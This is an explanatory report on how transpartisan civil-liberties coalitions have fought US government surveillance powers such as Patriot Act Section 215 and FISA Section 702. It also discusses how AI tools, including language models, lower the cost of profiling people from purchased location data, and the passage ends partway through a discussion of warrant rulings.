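# Cross-Ideological Coalitions Against Government AI Surveillance: Their Record and Their Use as a Model for AI Oversight

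## What are these coalitions, and what do they try to restrain?

Since the September 11 attacks in 2001, Congress has given the United States government broad powers to collect records of people's calls and messages. Civil-liberties organizations on the left and right, which agree on little else, have repeatedly worked together to limit those powers. They lobby for the same bills, sign the same letters and sometimes take the same side in court. Their allies in Congress are mostly progressive Democrats and libertarian-leaning Republicans. Their usual opponents are senior members of both parties on the intelligence committees and whichever administration is in office.

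Artificial intelligence has widened the dispute, because software now recognizes faces and license plates, and language models can read and summarize far more personal records than any staff of analysts could. Whether an alliance that formed against phone-record databases can restrain these tools, and serve as a model for overseeing AI more generally, depends first on what kind of alliance it is and what the law already forbids.

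### Agreement without a middle ground

A transpartisan coalition is an alliance of groups from opposite ends of politics that support the same measure for different reasons, without moving to the center. *How Conservatives and Progressives Will Work Together Next Year* (New America, 2016) contrasts it with the more familiar bipartisan deal, in which leaders near the middle of each party bargain until each has given something up. A transpartisan project starts at the edges, when an unlikely group on the left or right proposes an idea and finds allies on the other side who reached it from a different worldview. The paper's main example is prison reform, which liberals supported because they objected to structural racism and conservatives because they objected to an overgrown state. Neither side tried to discredit the other's reasons.

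In a 2017 essay excerpted in New America (2017), Heather Hurlburt of New America recalled why advocates thought such alliances would spread. They reasoned that polarization and purity tests had left centrist leaders with little incentive to work with the other party. But because the parties were closely matched, cross-party majorities were still possible, and advocates expected outsider factions in both parties to build them.

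New America was promoting the method as well as describing it, and its claim that the prison reformers cooperated "without compromising in the slightest" needs qualifying. Members of a transpartisan coalition keep their principles, but they have to bargain over a bill's terms, such as which agencies it covers or how long an emergency exception lasts.

In the fall of 2026, both kinds of alliance were active in the fight over Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which had lapsed in June. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reported that two senior Democrats, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, were pushing to renew it before the newly elected Congress took office. The plan was to use the annual defense authorization act, a must-pass bill, according to Baratta (2026) in *Intelligence Hawks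 Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*. Republicans wanted the same thing, which made this a typical case of centrist bipartisanship. More than 25 civil-society groups opposed the maneuver in a letter of November 12, according to the anoni.net community's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

Suppose a bill required every agency to get a warrant before acquiring Americans' phone-location data, even from a commercial broker. Coalition members might support it for different reasons, as these hypothetical arguments show. A libertarian might say that officials should not be able to spend taxpayers' money to avoid seeking a judge's approval. A progressive might point to the risks for people whom police already watch most closely, and for protesters, immigrants and women visiting abortion clinics. A gun-rights group might say that a list of phones regularly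 found at shooting ranges and gun shops comes close to a government register of gun owners. A Muslim civil-rights group might point to the tracking of phones at a mosque every Friday, and to the informants and watchlists of the years after 2001.

None of the four has to accept another's reasons. The gun-rights group may think the police treat minorities fairly, and the progressive may want a register of gun owners if Congress votes for one. They agree on a single clause in a bill and may disagree about the next.

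Real cases look much like this. In a 2026 Supreme Court dispute over phone-location data, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, joined the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) in a brief against what EFF called "a form of dragnet surveillance." The Pacific Legal Foundation, a libertarian law firm best known for defending property rights, filed its own brief. Speaking for the firm in *Supreme Court urged to restore Fourth Amendment protections for digital data*, Peikoff (2025) objected that the police had swept up information about many innocent bystanders. The justices who sided with the defendant also had different reasons. Five did so because people reasonably expect such data to stay private. Resch notes in *Surveillance for Sale* that Justice Neil Gorsuch reached the same result from a property-based understanding of the Fourth Amendment.

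### Warrants, and the ways around them

The Fourth Amendment protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against "unreasonable searches and seizures" (quoted in full in Bomboy (2026), *Justices say police access to geofence data falls under Fourth Amendment protection*). A warrant is a judge's order allowing a search, given when the government shows probable cause, meaning good reason to believe that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. The warrant must also describe with particularity the place to be searched and the things to be seized, so that officers cannot rummage. But if a court finds that an agency's act was not a "search" in the constitutional sense, the agency needs no warrant, so most legal fights over digital surveillance have been about what counts as a search.

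For decades the government won many Fourth Amendment cases through the third-party doctrine, the rule that a person largely loses the amendment's protection for information given to a company or other third party. The Supreme Court established the rule in *United States v. Miller* (1976), which held that a depositor had no legitimate expectation of privacy in his bank's records. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), it held the same for the telephone numbers a robbery suspect had dialed, since he had conveyed them to the phone company. This reasoning did little harm when companies held only a few facts about each customer. In 2012, Justice Sonia Sotomayor called the doctrine "ill suited to the digital age," in which people reveal a great deal about themselves to third parties while doing everyday tasks.

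The Court set a limit in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Prosecutors in a string of armed robberies had used a court order that requires less than probable cause to obtain 127 days of records showing which cell towers Timothy Carpenter's phone had connected to. The Court held, five to four, that acquiring such records is a search and that the government generally needs a warrant, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Takes Fourth Amendment Case about Cell Phone Location Data* (2018). Chief Justice John Roberts joined the four liberal justices and wrote the opinion. Roberts reasoned that phone-location records reveal intimate details of a person's life and that people don't really choose to share them, because a phone produces them whenever it is on. He also called the decision narrow. It left *Miller* and *Smith* in place and concerned records that the government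 had forced a company to produce.

It did not concern records that the government buys. In 2020, news broke that several agencies had bought location data from brokers for law enforcement (Rahbar 2022, *Laundering Data*). Brokers pay developers to put tracking code into ordinary phone apps, such as weather, coupon or dating apps, and they also collect the location details that apps broadcast when they auction advertising space. Resch lists Customs and Border Protection and Immigration and Customs Enforcement among the buyers. Records that the ACLU obtained from the Department of Homeland Security contained hundreds of thousands of location points, a small fraction of what one broker had made available.

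Critics call government purchases of personal data the "data broker loophole." Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, compared the practice to police without a warrant paying a landlord a hundred dollars for the spare key to a home. Representative Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, said that it yields data "you would never get a warrant for." The government answers that *Carpenter* limits when it can compel companies to hand over data, and that an agency may buy what any company may buy. *End-Running Warrants*, an article in a Yale law journal, cites an agency's statement of this position. In *Government Purchases of Private Data*, Tokson (2024) found that most, but not all, government bodies that had considered the question agreed.

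A Supreme Court ruling in June 2026 made the government's data purchases harder to defend but did not end the dispute over them. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the Court ruled six to three that police had conducted a search when they obtained a robbery suspect's location history from Google. The data placed a phone within about 20 meters every two minutes or so. The Court refused to exempt short periods or to apply the third-party doctrine just because Google held the records. Its language offers some support to both sides of the dispute over purchases. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that police intrude on a person's privacy "when they demand the information," and a purchase order is not a demand. But the Court's syllabus rejects the idea that people who use their phones in ordinary ways are sharing information that "can be freely passed on to the government." If that is right, it is hard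 to see why paying for the information should make a difference. No court appears to have settled the point, so the coalition has asked Congress to do so.

Most of the rest of the dispute concerns two statutes. The first, Section 215 of the Patriot Act (2001), allowed the government to seek an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, for "any tangible thing" relevant to a foreign-intelligence or terrorism investigation. The government used it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, a practice Congress banned in 2015. The provision lapsed in March 2020, but it remains in force for investigations or offenses that began before then, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026).

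Section 702, which Congress added to FISA in 2008, lets the government compel American communications companies to help it collect the messages of foreigners abroad without an individual warrant for each target. The FISA court approves the categories and procedures once a year, and ODNI estimates there were 349,823 targets in 2025. Targets also write to Americans, so the program "incidentally" captures Americans' communications, as EPIC's *The FISA Section 702 Debate* (2026) puts it. A US-person query is a search of the collected data for an American's communications. Agencies run these queries without a warrant, and critics call them backdoor searches.

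The coalition's main federal demands follow from these gaps. The groups that signed the November 2026 letter asked for a warrant or other court order before US-person queries and for an end to warrantless data purchases. Members of both parties had already proposed these measures in a bill, the Government Surveillance Reform Act. The government makes a serious case for Section 702, saying that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information from the program (Michigan Public, 2026). But that figure reflects the value of the whole collection, not how much would be lost if agents needed a judge's approval to search it for information about Americans.

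### What AI makes cheap

For most of the twentieth century, cost limited surveillance about as much as the law did. Following one car around the clock took teams of officers working in shifts. In a 2012 case about a GPS tracker, Justice Samuel Alito wrote that people had expected that the police "simply could not" secretly record every movement of a car over a long period. In *Carpenter*, the Court also gave weight to effort, describing phone-location data as "detailed, encyclopedic, and effortlessly compiled" (quoted in the UNC School of Government's *Carpenter v. United States*).

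Demand can rise very fast once that effort disappears. The *Chatrie* case began with a geofence warrant, which orders a company to identify the phones that were near a crime scene at a given time. Google received its first in 2016. It received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020, although the Court noted some uncertainty about how often the technique works. Google says it can no longer answer such warrants for location history because it moved that data from its servers to users' devices in July 2025.

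AI reduces the work of surveillance at two further points, one of which is identification. Automated license plate readers (ALPRs) are camera systems that record passing vehicles and make their movements searchable, and live face recognition software compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist in real time. Before such systems existed, an officer had to watch the footage and know whom to look for. Now a city can record every car that crosses an intersection and decide months later which one to look for.

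AI also lets agencies examine more of the data they buy. Brokers sell far more data than any agency has staff to study, so much of what the government bought used to go unexamined. Engadget's *Don't be surprised that the FBI is buying your location data* describes a commercial system that merges phone locations with social media and other sources into a live picture of an event. A language model can go further and summarize where each person in the data sleeps, whom they meet and what they seem to believe. Patel (2026), in *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, warns that access to commercial language models gives the Pentagon a powerful surveillance tool that it could use against Americans.

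A calculation with assumed figures illustrates the change. Suppose an agency wants to profile 100,000 people from records it has already bought. An analyst needs six hours per person and costs $60 an hour. A language model does the same reading for 50 cents of computing per person, and an analyst spends an hour checking one profile in every hundred.

| Illustration: 100,000 profiles | Analysts only | Language model with spot checks |
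|---|---|---|
| Analyst hours | 600,000 | 1,000 |
| Cost of analysts | $36 million | $60,000 |
| Cost of computing | none | $50,000 |
| Total | $36 million | $110,000 |

At 1,800 working hours a year, the first method takes a staff of about 333 for a full year. The second takes one person about seven months and costs roughly a three-hundredth as much. If computing cost ten times as much, the second method's total would still be only $560,000. These figures exclude the price of the data. They also exclude the harm to people whose profiles are wrong, which may outweigh any of the monetary costs, and a wrong profile costs no more to produce than an accurate one.

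A project that needs 333 analysts also needs a budget request, managers and many people who might object. When the same project needs one analyst, those checks mostly disappear, leaving whatever legal limits exist on acquiring and searching the data. Those limits therefore matter more to the coalition.

### Five results that are easy to confuse

Advocates and reporters often use "win" to describe different outcomes in fights against surveillance. A coalition may block or delay a bill, win a floor vote, pass a bill through one chamber, get a law enacted, or change what agencies do, and achieving one of these does not mean it will achieve the next.

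Blocking or delaying is the easiest goal to achieve when a power has a sunset date, when it expires unless the legislature renews it. Opponents of renewal then only have to prevent agreement. Section 702 expired this way on June 12, 2026, after Congress failed to agree on terms, but collection continued. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that under the law's transition rules, orders already in effect last until they expire, and the surveillance court had reportedly approved a year of collection in March. The government would generally need a separate court order for each target only after those orders expire. As of November 18, Congress had not settled whether the defense bill would restore the program, so opponents may have only delayed its renewal.

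Winning a floor vote means a majority of one chamber backs a proposal, often an amendment to a larger bill. The vote shows where members stand, but negotiators from the two chambers can later drop the amendment privately. Passing one chamber is a bigger step because the chamber has approved a whole bill. The bill still has no legal force, and it dies at the end of the two-year Congress if the other chamber does not act.

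Enacting a law changes legal powers, but not always in the way reformers wanted. The 2024 act that renewed Section 702 for two years wrote the FBI's internal rules on US-person queries into statute and largely ended queries made solely to find evidence of a crime. It did not require a warrant, and it widened the definition of foreign intelligence to include the international drug trade. In 2025 the surveillance court approved a new category of collection on that basis.

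Agencies can change what they do with or without a new law. The FBI made 119,383 US-person queries of Section 702 data in 2022 and 57,094 in 2023, according to *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, a government fact sheet. The count fell to 5,518 in 2024 and rose to 7,413 in 2025. More than half of the total drop came before the 2024 act, so the statute cannot explain all of it. ODNI credits technical controls, policy and the caution of individual employees as they applied the new act. The 94 percent fall from 2022 to 2025 is a large practical gain for Americans whose names agents might have searched, but the FBI, not a judge, still decides whether to run a query.

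## How did a left-right coalition end the bulk collection of phone records?

In June 2015, Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which barred the National Security Agency (NSA) from collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Guliani (2015), in *What's Next for Surveillance Reform After the USA Freedom Act*, wrote for the ACLU that the law was the first to restrict the government's surveillance authority since Congress passed FISA in 1978. Groups on the left and right had campaigned together since 2001 against the excesses of the Patriot Act, including Section 215, the provision behind the phone-records program, but they achieved very little until 2013. They succeeded after a leak, a court ruling and an expiration date had weakened their opponents. Even then, some of them opposed the resulting law because they thought it was so poor.

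### From ten principles to three demands

On September 20, 2001, nine days after the attacks, a coalition called In Defense of Freedom released a ten-point statement asking the country to consider new security proposals "calmly and deliberately." The ACLU's *In Defense of Freedom at a Time of Crisis* (2001) lists signers including the NAACP, Human Rights Watch and the Council on American-Islamic Relations, along with Gun Owners of America, the Eagle Forum and the American Conservative Union. More than 150 organizations eventually backed the statement, according to In Defense of Freedom's *Over Forty Groups Send Letter to Congress on 9-11 Commission Recommendations*. But the coalition took no position on any particular bill, so a member of Congress could agree with all ten points and still vote for the Patriot Act, which became law that October.

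The restraint that later mattered most came from inside Congress. Paul Weyrich, the head of the conservative Free Congress Foundation, recalled in *An unlikely group of patriots* (Weyrich, 2005) that Dick Armey, the House majority leader and a Republican suspicious of government power, could not get a better bill through but managed to attach expiration dates to some provisions, including Section 215. Congress would therefore have to vote on those provisions again by the end of 2005.

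The next alliance, Patriots to Restore Checks and Balances, organized around that date. The ACLU and several conservative organizations founded it in 2005, with Bob Barr, a former Republican congressman from Georgia, as its chair. The members included Americans for Tax Reform, the American Conservative Union and two gun-rights groups. Weyrich wrote that he detested much of what the ACLU stood for, but he joined because he and his colleagues knew no other way to get the attention of Congress and the press. The group's press conference drew seven television cameras and more than 40 reporters.

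The members had about twenty complaints about the Patriot Act, but Weyrich expected that pressing all of them would achieve nothing. After long discussion, they settled on three demands: strict monitoring of secret searches of homes and offices, a narrower definition of terrorism, and a requirement under Section 215 that agents show probable cause connecting a person with terrorism before seizing that person's records. They did not ask for repeal, and each group could still lobby on the other complaints by itself.

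Even these limited requests mostly failed. The alliance prepared radio ads for key congressional districts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Patriot Act Push Angers Some on Right*. PBS's *Patriot Act Passes House, Stalls in Senate* (2005) reported that the House voted 251 to 174 in December 2005 to renew the act, but the bill's supporters in the Senate lacked the 60 votes needed to end debate. Nearly every Democrat and four conservative Republicans held it up, according to The Nation's *Feingold Beats Bush In Patriot Act Fight*. The delay lasted about three months. The blocked bill made 14 provisions permanent and extended the business-records power to the end of 2009, according to Vote Smart's *PATRIOT Act Reauthorization*. The law that Congress passed in March 2006 did the same and did not require probable cause. Still, Section 215 kept an expiration date, which renewals in 2010 and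 2011 moved to June 1, 2015.

### Everyone's records, for fewer than 300 searches

On June 5, 2013, the press published a secret court order for phone records, the first of many documents leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. A Justice Department letter from that July, which Representative Zoe Lofgren placed in the Congressional Record (2013), describes the program. Phone companies handed over the numbers dialed and the date, time and length of each call, but not what anyone said. The NSA stored the records and could search them only for a phone number or other identifier that it reasonably suspected was associated with a specific terrorist organization. In 2012 it searched for fewer than 300 identifiers.

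Section 215 covered only records "relevant" to an authorized investigation. The department argued that the entire collection was relevant because analysts needed all of it to find the small part that concerned terrorists. Lofgren, a California Democrat, replied that this reading made every American's records relevant to 300 inquiries: "That's a joke." The two sides largely agreed about what the NSA was doing, but the government thought it was enough to restrict searches of records it already held, while its critics wanted the restriction to apply before it collected them.

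Before the 2010 renewal, the department had described bulk collection in a classified paper available to all members of Congress. The coalition's organizations could not read it. They had spent years warning about library, medical and gun records without knowing the government's main use of the provision.

Seven weeks after the first leak, Representatives Justin Amash, a libertarian Republican, and John Conyers, a liberal Democrat, both from Michigan, offered an amendment to the annual defense spending bill. It barred using the bill's money to carry out any Section 215 order that did not limit collection to records pertaining to a person under investigation. Jim Sensenbrenner, a Wisconsin Republican and the principal author of the Patriot Act, supported the amendment. Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Intelligence Committee, said that the phone records program and another program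 had stopped terrorist attacks 54 times. Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, argued that finding the few relevant records required collecting records in bulk, which the amendment would end.

The amendment lost, 205 to 217, with 94 Republicans and 111 Democrats in favor. If seven opponents had switched sides, it would have passed the House. Even then, it would have limited only one year's funds, and only if the Senate had agreed. But the vote came before the coalition had any large campaign under way, and the leaders of the intelligence committee had nearly lost on a program they said was saving lives.

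Their main argument got weaker that December. President Barack Obama had appointed a five-member Review Group that included a former deputy director of the CIA and a former White House counterterrorism adviser. After top-secret briefings, the group concluded that the phone records had been "not essential to preventing attacks" and that investigators could readily have obtained the information with conventional orders. Rogers's figure of 54 had combined two programs, while this finding covered only the phone records. Peter Swire, a member of the group, wrote for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that defenders of surveillance commonly tell critics they would want the power too if they knew the secrets. He thought that answer was much harder to give after the report.

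### A broad coalition fails in 2014

Sponsors from both parties introduced the first USA FREEDOM Act in October 2013. The House passed a version in May 2014 after removing nearly all the meaningful reforms, according to *USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 passes* (2015) in College & Research Libraries News. That is a librarians' journal, and librarians had lobbied for the bill.

A stronger Senate version attracted unusually broad support. New America's *USA FREEDOM Act* (2014) lists the National Rifle Association, FreedomWorks, the ACLU and the Council on American-Islamic Relations among its supporters, as well as Obama, his attorney general and the director of national intelligence. Ten large technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, also asked the Senate to pass it, partly because foreign customers had begun to doubt that American companies could keep data from the NSA.

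Even so, the motion to take up the bill received only 58 votes in November 2014, two short of the 60 it needed, and the bill died with that Congress. The senators who blocked it faced few consequences because the existing program continued.

### How the deadline changed the bargaining

The expiration date of June 1, 2015, reversed that advantage. In 2014, 41 senators could preserve bulk collection by blocking a reform bill, but as June approached, the same number could end it by blocking a renewal.

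On May 7, in a case brought by the ACLU, the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit ruled that Section 215 had never authorized bulk collection. Six days later the House passed a new version of the USA FREEDOM Act, 338 to 88. Senate Majority Leader Mitch McConnell, a Kentucky Republican, wanted to renew the expiring powers unchanged.

Outside Congress, a loose network known as the Civil Liberties Coalition had formed over the preceding months. The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA surveillance debate gives rise to bipartisan Civil Liberties Coalition* describes it as focused on one issue, with little interest in publicity. It included Credo Action and Demand Progress on the left and FreedomWorks on the right, and some members did not want to be linked publicly with others. The coalition generated at least 600,000 emails and tens of thousands of phone calls to congressional offices. Its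 groups divided the lobbying so that Quakers, digital-rights activists or FreedomWorks could each approach the members of Congress most likely to listen to them. FreedomWorks generated 10,000 calls from conservatives to warn McConnell that his own side would not accept an unchanged renewal.

The coalition disagreed on what it wanted instead. Most privacy advocates preferred the USA FREEDOM Act to McConnell's plan, but a large group thought the act was far too weak and demanded that the powers expire completely. David Segal, the executive director of Demand Progress, called this group a "vanguard, grassroots flank." Its members sincerely wanted expiration, and they also understood that demanding it was tactically useful. McConnell's allies preferred an unchanged renewal to the reform bill and the reform bill to expiration. If enough senators held out for expiration, an unchanged renewal could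 not pass, and the reform bill would become the best result surveillance supporters could get. If every group had endorsed the bill from the start, it would have been the most radical proposal under discussion, and McConnell could have bargained it down.

On Saturday, May 23, the Senate voted 57 to 42 in favor of taking up the House bill, three votes short of the 60 needed. McConnell then urged a two-month extension, according to the Congressional Record's *Cloture Motion* (2015), but Guliani recounts that he could not get even a single day. On Sunday, May 31, hours before the deadline, the Senate voted 77 to 17 to take up the bill, as recorded in Senate Democrats' *Wrap Up for Sunday, May 31, 2015* (2015). But Senator Rand Paul, also a Kentucky Republican, refused to let his colleagues speed up the proceedings, and the powers expired at midnight.

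McConnell made a last attempt to change the bill with three amendments. One would have weakened the role of outside advocates in the surveillance court, and another would have doubled the six-month transition to the new system. Any change would have sent the bill back to the House. The Senate rejected all three by margins of 10 to 14 votes, according to Senate Democrats' *Wrap Up for Tuesday, June 2, 2015* (2015). It then passed the House bill, 67 to 32, and Obama signed it that evening.

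Only 12 Senate Republicans voted to take up the bill on May 23. On June 2, 23 voted to pass it, according to the name-by-name tally in Just Security's *(Unadulterated) USA Freedom Act to become law*. They included all of the original 12 and 11 newcomers, among them John Cornyn, McConnell's deputy, and Charles Grassley, the chair of the Judiciary Committee. The comparison is imperfect because the first vote was procedural. Still, the House bill had not changed between the votes, while the powers that these senators wanted to keep had expired.

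### What the law changed and what it left alone

The NSA held the records under the old program, but under the new one they stayed with the phone companies, and the government had to ask the surveillance court for those connected with a "specific selection term," such as a phone number. As the Cato Institute explains, the government needed reasonable, articulable suspicion that the term was relevant to a terrorism investigation. It could then obtain the records of that number and of every number in contact with it. One order could still produce a lot of data. If a suspect had exchanged calls with 100 numbers, the government could obtain the records of all 100, and if each of those had 100 contacts, the records would identify up to 10,000 more numbers.

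Congress also banned bulk collection under two related powers, so that the government could not move the program to them. These were national security letters, which the FBI uses to demand records without a judge's approval, and orders to record the numbers a phone calls and receives calls from. The surveillance court had previously heard only the government's side, so the law created a panel of outside experts to argue for privacy in significant cases. It also required the government to publish more of the court's important opinions.

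Swire compared these provisions with the Review Group's 46 recommendations and found that each of the main ones matched something the group had proposed. He also noted that the group had wanted a general rule against bulk collection, while Congress prohibited it only under particular statutes. The law did not change Section 702 or limit Executive Order 12333, which governs much of the NSA's collection abroad. It revived the powers that had expired on June 1, including Section 215 in its narrower form, and extended them until December 2019.

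### Whether to accept the bill

That revival divided the coalition. Fight for the Future's *Senate Passes USA Freedom Act, Gives Government Back its Legal Tools* (2015) accused 67 senators of restoring the legal basis for mass surveillance. The Intercept quoted Segal's complaint that the law "actually made Americans less free" because it brought back certain surveillance powers that had lapsed.

Amash and Patrick Eddington, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, made a more legal argument. The Second Circuit had just ruled bulk collection unlawful under the existing statute. They argued that a new one could only help the government, whose lawyers had already stretched the word "relevant" to cover everything and would stretch the new terms too. Eddington cited a precedent from the previous decade, when Congress responded to an illegal surveillance program by legalizing it.

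Julian Sanchez, also at Cato, replied that the new wording was unlikely to override the court's decision. He argued that if the surveillance court would twist even clear language, it hardly mattered what Congress wrote, which was as much an argument against stronger bills as against this one. He also doubted that blocking these reforms would make others more likely. Senators Ron Wyden and Patrick Leahy, both Democrats, and Mike Lee, a Republican, also chose modest reform over none. The ACLU stayed neutral on the final bill but said it preferred expiration.

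Libertarians and progressives stood on both sides of the bill, and one think tank had scholars in each camp. In the Senate, Paul voted no along with Tammy Baldwin, a Democrat, and Bernie Sanders, an independent, and all three apparently wanted stricter limits. The camps disagreed mostly about what would happen if the powers stayed expired. Opponents of the bill expected the lapse, backed by the court ruling, to last, while supporters expected Congress to restore the powers eventually, perhaps after another attack and on worse terms.

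Later events supported Sanchez on the legal question, since there is no public sign that the government used the new law to resume bulk collection under Section 215. The act's supporters hoped it would be a first step and named Section 702 as the next target, but they have not won a warrant requirement there.

### The replacement program and the lapse of 2020

The narrower program did not work well. The NSA kept unintentionally receiving data it had no authority to collect, and in 2018 it decided to delete three years of phone records. It suspended the program in 2019. *Rightsizing U.S. Surveillance Authority*, a commentary from a technology trade group's Disruptive Competition Project, reports that a federal oversight board found the program had cost more than $100 million and had produced unique intelligence only twice.

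Section 215 was due to expire again in March 2020, after a short extension. By then many Republicans had a new grievance over serious errors and omissions that the Justice Department's inspector general had found in the FBI's applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. On March 11 the House voted 278 to 136 for a bill that renewed Section 215 while ending the phone-records program, which the NSA had already abandoned. The bill's sponsors had canceled a committee session when it became clear that members would vote to strengthen its privacy protections, according to the Brennan Center for Justice's *Surprising Senate Vote Signals New Hope for Surveillance Reform* (2020). The Senate did not act in time, and the powers lapsed on March 15.

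In May the Senate voted on three amendments:

| Amendment | What it would have done | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Lee–Leahy | Given outside advocates a larger role in the surveillance court and required the government to disclose evidence against its own case | 77–19, adopted |
| Wyden–Daines | Required a warrant for Americans' web browsing and search histories | 59–37, one short of the 60 needed |
| Paul | Barred the use of FISA to target Americans | 11 in favor, rejected |

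McConnell had circulated talking points against the Wyden–Daines amendment that gave examples of terrorism cases in which easy access to search histories might be crucial. The Brennan Center thought the talking points may have backfired by giving senators the impression that the government was already collecting such histories without warrants. Twenty-four Republicans voted for the amendment, and ten Democrats voted against it. Sanders and Patty Murray, a Democrat, were absent and would probably have supported it, so it likely would have passed if both had voted.

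The Senate then passed the amended bill, 80 to 16, but Trump threatened to veto it, House leaders withdrew it from the floor, and the two chambers never agreed on a text. Section 215 has stayed lapsed, which gave reformers the expiration that Segal had wanted in 2015. The court reforms, which had the most support of any amendment, with 77 senators in favor, never became law.

### How much the coalition caused

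Swire wrote that a law like the USA FREEDOM Act has "innumerable parents." Comparing the act with the bill that failed in 2014 helps to separate these causes, because much the same supporters backed both bills.

| | November 2014 | June 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Left-right coalition | In favor | Mostly in favor, with a wing demanding expiration |
| Administration and technology companies | In favor | In favor |
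| Appeals court ruling | None | Bulk collection unlawful |
| Senate majority | Democratic | Republican |
| If the Senate did nothing | Program continued | Program ended |
| Result | Blocked, 58–42 | Passed, 67–32 |

A broad coalition with the president's support was not enough, since reform failed in the Senate that looked more favorable to it and passed in the next one. The deadline is the most likely reason for the difference, followed by the court ruling. Armey had created the deadline fourteen years before the 2015 coalition's win, and later Congresses had kept it. The ruling came from a coalition member's lawsuit, but the ACLU could have brought that case without conservative partners. Both the lawsuit and the reform bill followed Snowden's leak. Until then, the alliance had fought Section 215 for twelve years without knowing about the bulk collection program.

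The coalition probably had more influence over when and on what terms bulk collection ended than over whether it ended. By 2015 the president, his intelligence chiefs and an appeals court had all accepted or required a change, so the program was unlikely to survive much longer in its old form. But McConnell needed only a short extension to reopen the bill, and he did not get one. The 12 Republicans who broke with him on May 23 did so before the powers expired, so pressure from the right is a plausible part of the explanation. The evidence for that pressure's effect comes mostly from the campaigners, and no one appears to have measured whether the 600,000 emails changed any votes.

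The coalition deserves less credit for what came later. The NSA gave up the replacement program because of its cost, low value and technical failures. In 2020, progressive and libertarian objections helped stop the renewal bill, but so did a president angry about the surveillance of his own campaign.

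## Why has the warrant rule for foreign-intelligence data kept failing?

After 2015 the coalition's main target was Section 702, the program that collects the communications of foreigners abroad, including their communications with Americans. The coalition wanted to require officials to get a warrant before searching that collection for an American's communications. The House voted on versions of this rule five times between 2014 and 2024. It approved two, rejected two and tied on the last, and none became law. Section 702 itself expired in June 2026, mainly because of a dispute over something else.

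### From a foreigner's inbox to an FBI search

When Congress wrote FISA in 1978, the law did not cover foreigners abroad. By 2008, many of the people American agencies wanted to watch were using American email and internet companies (House Intelligence Committee, 2023), and Section 702 let the government collect from those companies. The government can target a foreigner if it reasonably believes the person is abroad and expects them to have foreign intelligence, even if it doesn't suspect them of a crime. It then gives a company the target's email address or phone number, and the company must hand over the messages.

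Suppose the target is a shipping agent in Istanbul who may know about sanctioned oil, and one of his customers is a furniture importer in Ohio. His email provider gives the NSA his messages, including the importer's invoices and a note explaining that she paid late because her daughter was in the hospital. The law forbids the agencies to target her, or to target him to reach her, but they may store her messages.

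House Intelligence Committee Democrats, led by Jim Himes, stress in a fact sheet that the program captures an American's information only if a target is talking to, or about, that American. The word "about" considerably widens the group of Americans affected, because two foreigners who discuss the importer can put her name in the database even if she has never written to either of them.

The US-person query comes later, when an FBI agent types the importer's email address into a system that works much like an internet search engine and gets back her correspondence with the shipping agent. The FBI receives only a small share of the collection, from targets connected with its own national-security investigations, while the NSA and the CIA can search more. The surveillance court has approved general rules for these searches, but no judge has considered whether there is a reason to read the importer's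 mail.

Reformers have proposed two versions of the warrant rule. The stricter version requires an agent to get a warrant before running a search. The milder one lets the agent run the search but requires a warrant to read the results. The milder version would require far fewer warrants, because a search that finds nothing would not need one.

### The case for a warrant

The FBI's improper searches gave the coalition its best evidence. Between 2020 and early 2022, FBI staff ran more than 278,000 searches that did not meet the legal standard, according to *FBI Section 702 query violations*, an online encyclopedia article. They searched for Black Lives Matter protesters, participants in the January 6 attack on the Capitol, journalists, members of Congress, campaign donors and crime victims, so progressives and conservatives could each find people from their own side among those searched. The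 surveillance court called the violations "persistent and widespread."

Defenders of the program answer that malicious searches are rare and that the FBI has since tightened its controls. Searches did fall steeply after 2022, which supports them, but rose again in 2025. In January 2026, Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, a civil-liberties group, also told Congress that the FBI does not track all of its searches, so the true number may be much higher (Goitein 2026). And because the FBI enforces these controls itself, how well they work depends on who is running it.

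In September 2023 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reported that Section 702 was valuable but that searches for Americans posed one of its most serious privacy risks. Three of the five members recommended that the surveillance court approve each of these searches, requiring probable cause only when agents were looking for evidence of a crime. For other searches, the judge would use the agents' existing test of whether the search is reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence. The two Republican-appointed members dissented. The majority's proposal was weaker than what most of the coalition wanted, but it would have taken the decision away from the agency doing the searching.

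The most important court ruling came in the terrorism case of Agron Hasbajrami, a lawful permanent resident whom agents arrested in September 2011 as he tried to board a flight to Turkey on his way to Pakistan. He pleaded guilty to attempting to support terrorists, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years. The government revealed only after the sentencing that some of its evidence came from Section 702 surveillance. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026) traces the long litigation that resulted.

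The Second Circuit appeals court held that the government needed no warrant to collect Hasbajrami's emails with a foreign target. But it treated searching the stored emails for his name as "a separate Fourth Amendment event" and compared this to searching a phone lawfully seized during an arrest, for which police still need a warrant. The court sent the case back because the record contained too little information about the searches.

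In 2025 the district court became the first court to rule that such searches presumptively require a warrant. The government relied on the foreign-intelligence exception, which applies when getting a warrant would hinder urgent work. The judge agreed that the exception could cover these searches. But agents had made them over many months, and the judge found it "simply inconceivable" that seeking a warrant would have frustrated them.

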